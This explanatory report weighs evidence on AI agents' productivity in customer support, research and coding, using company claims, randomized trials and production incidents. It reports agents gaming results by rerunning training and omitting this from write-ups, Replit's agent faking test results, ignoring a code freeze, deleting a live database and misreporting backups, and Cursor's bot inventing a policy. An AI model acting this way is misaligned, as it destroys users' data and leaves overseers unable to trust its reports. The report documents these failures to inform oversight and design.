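T-Tech's 80.8% and Taobao's 2% differ partly because they count different things. Taobao's figure excludes the conversations its simple chatbot had already solved. At T-Tech, the older bot left 36.7% of conversations to support workers, and the agent left 19.2%. If the agent could also close everything the older bot could, it finished about 48% of the conversations that would otherwise have needed a human (17.5/36.7). That 48% is fairer to compare with Taobao's 2%, and it is still far larger.

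Support workers' time per customer fell by 30%, while the number of conversations that reached them fell by 48%. The remaining conversations therefore seem to have taken about a third longer on average (0.696/0.523 ≈ 1.33), as we would expect if the agent handled the easier ones.

The test is good evidence that a newer agent can beat an older bot on a narrow topic. But it had no group in which support workers answered every customer, and Stoianov and colleagues don't report customer ratings, so it can't show whether customers still prefer humans, as they did at Taobao. The agent could also look up information but not change anything in a customer's account.

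Another T-Tech team, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), did compare an agent with support workers in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. They trained a model on records of what workers did in the company's support software. A second model estimates whether a worker would approve each important step, such as sending a message, and a human takes over when the score is too low. In a seven-day randomized test with about 15,500 customers per group, this system cut workers' time per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Evaluators who didn't know which system had handled a chat found no significant difference in quality.

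That agent finished 45% of sessions without a human, but the figure includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying. If the customer wrote again later, T-Tech counted that as a new session, so some of the 45% may be sessions in which the customer gave up or later came back. The time saving is more convincing because it is an average per customer, which includes the work when someone returns. Borovkov and colleagues don't say when they ran the test, so it may not show what agents could do in 2025.

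Agents can also change what a company offers its customers. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, describes an undated randomized experiment with nearly one million customers of an online shopping platform. An AI system examined the evidence for a complaint and offered some customers a partial refund without requiring a return. The platform paid out more in refunds but saved on processing, and customers bought more afterwards, so profits rose. Some customers also showed signs of exploiting the offer. The comparison group had to return products for a refund, so the result combines the effect of the AI with that of a more convenient refund policy. Support workers making the same offer might have achieved much of the gain, but probably at a higher cost.

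Wu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, registered an independent trial comparing an agent with support workers. It was due to run from March to October 2026, and its registry entry contains no results. Students play customers with assigned problems and don't know whether a human or the agent is answering, which could help show whether people dislike an agent's answers or just the idea of talking to AI. However, only three support workers are on duty at a time, and students with invented problems have less reason to get angry than customers waiting for a refund.

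## Support automation at Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Few companies that use support agents have published experiments like those at Taobao and T-Tech. The best-known figures come from press releases, earnings calls and interviews, and executives have cited them as a reason to employ fewer people. Klarna reported that its agent did the work of hundreds of support workers, and Salesforce reported that it needed thousands fewer support workers. Commonwealth Bank announced job cuts for similar reasons but withdrew them after a union disputed its account of call volumes.

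### Klarna's 700 and 853 full-time workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a support agent built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. Klarna calls it an assistant, but it answers customers by itself. The company's announcement about the first month, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, made these claims:

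- The agent had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's support chats.
- It did the work of 700 full-time support workers.
- Customers resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.
- Customers were as satisfied as they were with support workers.

OpenAI published the same list on its site. This isn't independent confirmation, because OpenAI supplied the technology and the figures came from Klarna.

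Klarna's figure of 700 workers doesn't follow from the other numbers. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken a support worker 11 minutes, they would have filled about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 2,600 people at 160 hours each. Klarna may have reached a lower number because its workers handled several chats at once, or because the 11 minutes included time spent waiting. Either explanation is reasonable, but the result could differ by a factor of three or four depending on the assumptions.

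The fall from 11 minutes to 2 is also hard to interpret. Klarna seems to have compared the agent's chats with those that people handled before the launch. If the agent resolved mostly simple questions and left the hard ones to support workers, its chats would be shorter and lead to fewer repeat inquiries even if it worked no better than a person. A fair test would have randomly assigned customers to the agent or a support worker during the same month.

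Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, initially drew broad conclusions from these results. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stopped hiring and had used an AI-generated version of Siemiatkowski to present one set of quarterly results, because he wanted to prove that AI could eventually replace all jobs. By November 2025, however, Klarna had scaled back its plans to replace support workers, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the outlet that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

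Klarna kept using and promoting the agent. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it now did the work of more than 853 full-time support workers and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive describes this as a rise from 700 at the beginning of the year. But Klarna had already reported 700 in February 2024, so either the agent's workload hardly grew during 2024 or nobody had updated the number.

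The 22% increase from 700 to 853 doesn't necessarily mean the agent improved. Klarna reported that the value of purchases made through its service grew 32% in the last quarter of 2025. If the number of chats grew roughly in line with purchases, an agent that handled the same share of chats as before would have done more than 22% extra work.

The $60 million may not be separate evidence either. Klarna may have calculated it by multiplying the number of workers by what each would have cost, in which case an error in the number of workers carries over to the $60 million. The total comes to about $70,000 for each of the 853 workers if it covers one year, or about $40,000 per worker per year if it covers the 21 months since the launch, and both are possible.

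Klarna's accounts provide a better check. The prospectus for its stock market listing shows that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, as Fintech Takes points out. That is a fall of 16% in the year before the agent's launch and 15% in the year of the launch. Klarna was already cutting these costs by other means, and the agent didn't visibly speed up the decline. The agent may still have helped, because the earlier savings might have run out, but the accounts don't show what support would have cost in 2024 without it.

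Klarna's results for the end of 2025, published in February 2026, cover the whole company. Revenue had grown by 104% since late 2022 while the number of employees had fallen by 49%, and revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, 3.6 times its 2022 level. (The first two figures imply a factor of 4.0, so Klarna presumably used different periods.) Revenue is a closer measure of output than the number of chats. But these results can't show how much the support agent contributed, because much of the comparison period came before it existed, and revenue per employee also rises when a company replaces its own staff with contractors.

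### Salesforce's support headcount

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relationships, including Agentforce, a platform other companies can use to build agents. In early 2025, Salesforce began using Agentforce to answer questions on its own help site. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, called Salesforce "customer zero" for the product, so the results also served as advertising.

On a podcast in late August 2025, Benioff said that the agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, about as many as support workers had, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that he had therefore cut the support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000. The reduction is 44%, which ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* rounds to almost 50%.

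Support costs had fallen by much less than staff numbers, about 17% since the start of 2025, according to Burleigh (2025). If pay makes up most of the cost of support, a 44% cut in staff should eventually save much more. The jobs may have disappeared gradually, with most of the saving still to come. The people who left may also have been paid less than those who stayed, or Salesforce may have included the cost of running the AI agents in its support costs.

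Salesforce later said that it had moved hundreds of support engineers to growing parts of the business and left other positions unfilled, so the smaller support department doesn't mean that 4,000 people lost their jobs. The company still pays the engineers it moved, so it saves less than the fall in support staff suggests, although those engineers may now be doing more valuable work.

To measure how much work the agents took over, we would need to know how many conversations support workers handled in a similar period before the launch. If they handled 3 million, the agents took over half of them. If they handled 2 million, the agents took over only 500,000, and their other million conversations were new. Those might come from customers who would previously have searched the help pages or given up. Answering them may be useful, but it doesn't reduce the need for support workers.

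The satisfaction scores have the same weakness as Klarna's. If customers bring simple questions to the agents and complicated faults to support workers, similar scores don't show that the agents would do as well as the workers with the same customers. When Taobao assigned its agent at random, customers gave lower ratings to the chats it was eligible to handle.

Salesforce later put the total at 2.6 million conversations "a few months" after the launch, with 63% resolved. That doesn't match Benioff's figure of 1.5 million in late August, so the two figures probably cover different periods or different kinds of conversation. At 63%, the agents resolved about 1.6 million conversations and left about 1 million unresolved. Some of the unresolved ones presumably added to the support workers' load, so both of Benioff's totals may include some of the same work.

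### How repeat contacts distort the figures

Customers care whether their problems are solved, but a resolution rate usually counts chats. The number of chats differs from the number of problems when a customer has to come back. Suppose 100 customers each have one problem. The agent marks 60 of their chats as resolved and passes the other 40 to support workers. The next day, 20 of the 60 customers return because the answer didn't work. The agent solves 10 of their problems and passes the other 10 on.

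| | Chats | Marked as resolved by the agent | Passed to a support worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Second contact | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 70 | 50 |

The agent solved 50 of the 100 problems, but the company can report that it resolved 70 of 120 chats, or 58%. The 70 include 20 chats that failed, and those failures led to 20 more chats for the agent to handle.

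The same error inflates claims about how many full-time workers an agent replaces. Suppose support workers need 10 minutes per chat and, without the agent, would have solved all 100 problems at the first attempt, in 1,000 minutes. The 70 chats marked as resolved appear to save 700 minutes. With the agent, however, the workers still spend 500 minutes handling 50 chats, so the agent saves only 500. A company that claimed on this basis that its agent did the work of 700 full-time workers would have saved the work of 500.

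Support workers don't solve every problem at the first attempt either. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact within a week. A company therefore needs to compare the agent's retrial rate with that of support workers handling similar problems. If people fail just as often, the agent's saving could be larger than in the example.

Even an accurate count of the workers saved measures labour, not output. A support department's output is the problems it solves, and in the example it solves 100 with or without the agent. With the agent, support workers spend half as much time on them, which is a gain in productivity if the agent costs less than the time it saves. Output would rise only if the company solved more problems, or solved them better, for example by answering at night when nobody was previously available.

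### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank linked 45 of them to a new voice bot that talks to customers who phone its inquiries line. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman who originally justified the bot by saying it automated "simple queries", so it may have been less capable than Klarna's agent.

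The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the reduction had already happened, while The Market Online reports that the bank expected it. The difference matters because a forecast of fewer calls is a much weaker reason to dismiss people than a measured fall.

Even if the figure was accurate, 2,000 calls a week is surprisingly little work for 45 people. In a standard Australian week of 38 hours, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes per call. If a simple call takes 10 minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is the working time of about 9 people. Breaks, training and notes would raise that number somewhat, but probably not to 45. Perhaps the bank expected other savings as well, or some of the 45 jobs were part-time.

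The Finance Sector Union disputed that calls had fallen. Its August announcement, *WIN*, relayed members' reports that calls were rising, that the bank was offering overtime and that team leaders were answering phones. The union had an interest in saving the jobs and relied on its members' observations, but it also said the bank had refused to be open about call volumes, which could have settled the argument. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

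The bank reversed the decision in August. It conceded that workloads had increased and that the 45 jobs were not redundant, according to a summary of Australian Financial Review reporting in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank also confirmed to Information Age that its original finding had been wrong. Chalmers (2025) reported in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'* that the bank apologised to the workers and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and leaving with a payout.

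Both sides could have been right about the bot, although some coverage treated the reversal as proof that it had failed. Suppose support workers used to take 50,000 calls a week. If the bot handles 2,000 of them but a change in interest rates prompts 3,000 more customers to phone, support workers now take 51,000 calls. The bank then needs more people than before, even though the bot has saved work. Alternatively, the bot may have frustrated customers, who then called again. To tell these explanations apart, the bank would have had to compare its inquiries line with a similar one without the bot, or send only a random share of callers to the bot.

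Commonwealth Bank could have avoided its staffing mistake without a comparison of that kind. The number and length of calls reaching support workers would have been enough to show that the 45 people still had work to do.

### Goldman Sachs's reviews of earnings reports

Klarna and Salesforce gave more figures than most companies do. Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker reviewed what S&P 500 companies told investors about the last quarter of 2025. Management at 70% of them discussed AI, and 54% linked it to productivity and efficiency. Only 10% quantified its effect on specific uses, and only 1% quantified its effect on earnings. Among those that measured specific uses, the median productivity gain was about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, March 2026).

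Even if every published figure is accurate, the 30% is probably much higher than the typical gain, because companies choose whether to publish their results. Suppose 100 companies measure what AI did for their support departments. Ten find a gain of 30% and tell investors, while the other 90 find a gain of 5% and don't mention it. The median reported gain would be 30%, even though the median across all 100 companies is 5%. A company can also try AI in several departments and report only the best result.

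Companies also define productivity gains in their own ways. One may count chats that its agent marked as resolved, while another counts lines of code or asks its staff how much time they saved. Executives seem to overestimate the gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind those the executives perceived.

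Most discussion of AI and productivity on earnings calls is about future gains rather than results. According to CIO Dive, the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which covers calls from 2000 to 2025, puts the share about future gains at about 95%, compared with about 75% for productivity discussion that didn't involve AI.

Walker found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, which is compatible with a real gain of 30% in some support departments. A 30% rise in output per hour cuts the time needed for the same work by 23% (1 − 1/1.3), not the 30% that Lichtenberg's article implies for software development. If support accounts for 5% of a company's working hours, that saves about 1% of the total. Fewer than 20% of American workplaces used AI for any business function at the time, so an effect this small would be very hard to find in national statistics.

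Goldman's later reviews found little change in what companies could measure. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports that for the second quarter of 2026, 11% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on a specific use and 2% quantified its effect on earnings. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* notes that median earnings grew by 17% at companies that reported productivity gains and 14% at the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence that AI raised earnings, since companies that are doing well may have more money to spend on AI and more good news to share.

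In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, concluded that AI had produced no financial payoff outside the technology industry. His evidence, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, was that revenue per worker, after inflation, was rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Revenue per worker is a reasonable measure of output, but an average over hundreds of companies would barely change if a few of them improved their support departments. Goldman still expects AI investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity and profits.

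In March, Goldman found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and employment. By October, American industries outside manufacturing that used more AI had significantly slower employment growth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman's December update lists customer service among the occupations where AI is holding employment down.

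Slower hiring doesn't show that agents have raised output per worker. Walker noticed in March that some companies were becoming reluctant to hire because they expected productivity gains that had not yet arrived. Commonwealth Bank went further and tried to cut 45 jobs while the workload was growing.

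## Agents doing research work

Research output is harder to count than pull requests or support chats. An analyst may spend a month on one report, and the report's value depends on whether it is right and whether anyone acts on it. The best-known agents for this work in 2025 were "deep research" agents, which find sources online and write a report with citations. Google launched one in December 2024, and OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025.

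Suppose a consultant asks such an agent why heat pump sales in Poland have fallen. The agent first splits the question into parts, such as prices, subsidies and the cost of gas, and may ask which years matter. It then searches the web, opens some of the results and picks out useful figures and passages. Its next searches depend on what it has read. If two pages give different sales figures, it might look for the original statistics. When it has enough material, or reaches a limit on time or steps, it writes the report and links its statements to the pages it used. The whole process usually takes between a few minutes and half an hour.

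Early errors carry over into the report. If the search misses a source behind a paywall, the agent may rely on a blog post that misquotes it. The agent can also misread a table, or link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it. Readers can easily miss a wrong link, because a sentence with a working link looks as if someone has checked it.

### What a measure of research output would need

The time an agent takes to produce a draft is a poor measure of the time it saves, because someone still has to check the draft. Suppose an analyst needs 10 hours to write a report with 60 citations. With an agent, the analyst spends 3 hours giving instructions and editing the draft, and another 4 hours checking the citations at 4 minutes each, so the agent saves 3 hours.

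If the analyst checks only 20 of the citations, the saving grows to 5 hours and 40 minutes. But if 3 of the 60 citations are false, a random check of 20 will miss two of them on average and has a 29% chance of missing all three. A study of time savings therefore also has to count the errors left in the finished report, ideally by having experts check it without knowing how the analyst wrote it.

If a company commissions five market reports instead of one because they have become cheap, its output has risen only if the extra four improve a decision or save somebody work.

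The research projects by agents that attracted attention in 2025 didn't measure changes in output. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two that relied on peer review. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a main conference had accepted a paper by its agent Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

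Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

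Later tests have been more careful, but none compares analysts, consultants or scientists doing their normal jobs with and without an agent. METR compared people using two different AI models. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by the research institute Epoch AI, agents worked alone. These tests are therefore weaker evidence of how agents changed output than the coding and support studies.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

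AI tools that were not agents caused one well-documented failure in paid research work in 2025, so the case may be relevant to agents only as a contrast. In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its system for penalizing jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted journalists that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025).

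Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the review, include the first errors a journalist raised. Deloitte had cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages. It had also cited an article that apparently didn't exist and given the wrong title for a real one by Terry Carney. Deloitte used Carney's article to support a point about software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

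Deloitte (2025) described its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance. The employment department had agreed to one use, analysing the system's code with a set of tools based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. They also entered the list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte found that these tools had introduced the false citations.

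As Deloitte describes it, staff gave the AI text and it returned text, so these tools were assistants that didn't search for sources or carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. A deep research agent would probably have been less likely to invent a book, because it works from pages it has opened, but it could still have cited Carney's article for a claim the article doesn't support.

The corrected report made it easy to confuse the tools for analysing code with those Deloitte had blamed for the citations. Fortune reported that the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte explained in a letter to the employment department that it had updated the report to record the agreed tools for analysing code, which were not the ones it had blamed.

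Deloitte's account of its checks also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 fee. At an assumed A$300 an hour, that is about 325 hours of work, almost certainly more than the AI saved on citations and one summary. Deloitte also had to review the whole report again. By December, the partner responsible was leaving and the Finance Department was asking other agencies about Deloitte's work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

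Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but false citations make the claim harder for readers to check. The case can't show how common such failures are, because accurate reports don't make the news and many false citations may go unnoticed.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

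For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference. The first paper scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second scored 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

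The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. It then argued that no such detection method could exist, a conclusion that one of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

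Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers found many of the flaws that the human authors later criticized. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. It made better use of real data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also managed its budget badly, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

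Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review.

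The successful engineering may matter more for productivity than the rejections. A researcher who chooses the approach and the data could leave the experiments to an agent and work on something else. The study didn't measure how much time that would save.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a better way to train a language model that had already completed its initial training. The task had a numerical score, and the researchers compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

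On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many runs can look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

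Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The tasks may explain the difference, since a research paper can report a failure, while Epoch AI asked its agents to beat a score. Either way, an expert has to check an agent's research before relying on it, and the time spent checking reduces the saving.

Newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, which it probably knew from its training data, but it didn't credit the original. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

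A published method is a demanding standard because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Many human attempts with the same computing time would also fail. Sol's 15% is a share of one method's gain, so it doesn't measure how much of a researcher's work an agent can do.

### Everyday research tasks

Most paid research is less ambitious than inventing a training method. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested agents on its staff's regular work, such as planning projects and designing graphics. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

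A score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent saves 65% of the time a task takes. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

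Agents did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. Their successes in mathematics fit this pattern, because a proof is either valid or not, which makes it much easier to verify than a consultant's recommendation. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account of Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. METR cautions that even when the prompt is simple, the result can depend on human expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

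All these tests used models from 2026, so they are only indirect evidence about 2025. Earlier agents were generally weaker, so they probably couldn't have completed comparable research projects alone either. When Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate parts of Ho's job in February 2026, AI failed every task. But an agent that fails a whole task can still save time on part of it. A consultant in 2025 might have used an agent to find sources, then read them and written the report alone. These tests don't measure how much time that would have saved or whether it would have improved the report.

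## Failures in production and tests of reliability

An agent that can change a live database or reply to customers may do damage before anyone checks its work, whereas someone can correct a mistake in a draft before it does harm. Agents did such damage to a user of Replit and to customers of Cursor in 2025. Most developers who answered a survey that year let their agents take only a few steps before a human intervened. Agents' test scores have risen quickly since then, but most tests leave out the work of checking, so they are a poor guide to how much more people can produce.

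### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit lets people build apps by describing what they want in plain language, which its users call vibe coding. Its agent writes the code and tests parts of it, and the user can then publish the app. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days using Replit to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. He had a prototype within hours and soon called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). In three and a half days, he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan.

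On 18 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with made-up data and giving him false test results. Then he discovered that it had deleted his database. SaaStr lost records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent could do this because Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realized. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that destroyed the live data.

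The agent also told Lemkin that Replit couldn't restore the database because every version was gone. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so it couldn't guide users through a recovery.

Much of the coverage described the agent as panicking and lying, partly because its own messages used such language. Those messages are poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its earlier actions, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups. The agent's permissions explain the deletion better than the supposed panic does. The code freeze was only an instruction typed into a chat, so the agent could still delete data. If Lemkin had been able to remove its access to the live database, the same commands would have failed.

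Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within 72 hours Masad had announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically keep test data and live data in separate databases.
- Users would be able to restore earlier versions more easily.
- The agent would have access to Replit's documentation.
- A planning mode would let users discuss ideas with the agent without risking their code.

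Separate databases are the most important of these changes, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Replit now gives published apps their own production database, although users with an older type of development database have to turn this on when they publish. Code freezes were harder to enforce. The agent broke another one on 20 July, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would prevent this.

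Lemkin remained fairly positive about vibe coding but told Fortune (2025) that it wasn't ready for many commercial uses. A count of the code written over his nine days would leave out the time he spent recovering the data and identifying which of the agent's other results were false.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, some Cursor users found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed customer support, and an AI bot named "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", a policy that did not exist.

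The bot answered support emails before any human saw them. It may not have been an agent in the strict sense, since news reports don't mention it using tools or taking actions, but like the agent at Taobao, it answered customers by itself.

The user posted the reply on Reddit, where other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, took three hours to correct the mistake. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, also reports cancellations, but nobody has published how many there were.

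The real cause of the logouts seems to have been a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. On slow connections, it created unwanted login sessions. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The labels give customers a reason to doubt a strange answer, but the bot could still cite a policy that doesn't exist.

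This failure might not have shown up in the retrial rate, which doesn't count customers who leave. The bot also hid the bug by telling at least one customer that everything was working as intended. A support worker who received several complaints about logouts might have reported a fault to the developers instead.

An invented policy can also cost a company money directly. Fisher recalls a February 2024 ruling that required Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had misled them about claiming a discount after buying a full-price ticket.

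Customers discovered both failures and made them known by complaining publicly. We can't estimate how common such failures are from these cases or from Deloitte's false citations.

### How companies limited their agents in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked people who build agents how they keep them reliable. They received 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and focused on the 86 from people whose agents were in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams between April and November. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the survey's percentages come from far fewer than 86 people.

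Most of these agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a human stepped in, and 47% said fewer than 5. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the main steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always checks the patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks.

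Teams also restricted what their agents could do. One agent that investigated outages could read information from the live system and write a bug report, but an engineer had to make any changes. Replit's agent had no such limit when it deleted Lemkin's data.

Human review was the most common way to check an agent's work. Among the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% used it, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined several methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback and on A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions.

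The researchers identify reliability as the biggest problem in developing agents. Among respondents, 38% gave top priority to "core technical performance", a category that includes reliability as well as how well a system handles unusual inputs and large numbers of users. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

The survey is less informative about whether the agents increased output. Although 80% of respondents had built their agents to raise productivity, only 39% had compared them with people or non-agent software. Some interviewed teams reported that their agents were ten times faster than people. Teams usually measured how long a task took, which doesn't show how many errors they had to correct later.

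Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks, and they advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The sample also leaves out companies that gave up on an agent before the survey, so it probably overstates how well agents worked. It covers the people who build agents, so it doesn't show how many steps developers let a product such as Claude Code take.

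### Why long tasks are fragile

Limiting an agent to a few steps makes sense because small risks add up quickly. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is:

*P* = *r*^*n*

At 99% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50). The table gives the chance of success for other task lengths and levels of reliability.

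| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Human checks can keep a long task from failing, but they take time. Suppose a person checks the 50-step task after every 10 steps, spots every mistake and has the agent repeat any block that went wrong. The agent then always finishes the task, but the person has to check its work at least five times, and the agent has to repeat a block about once in every two tasks.

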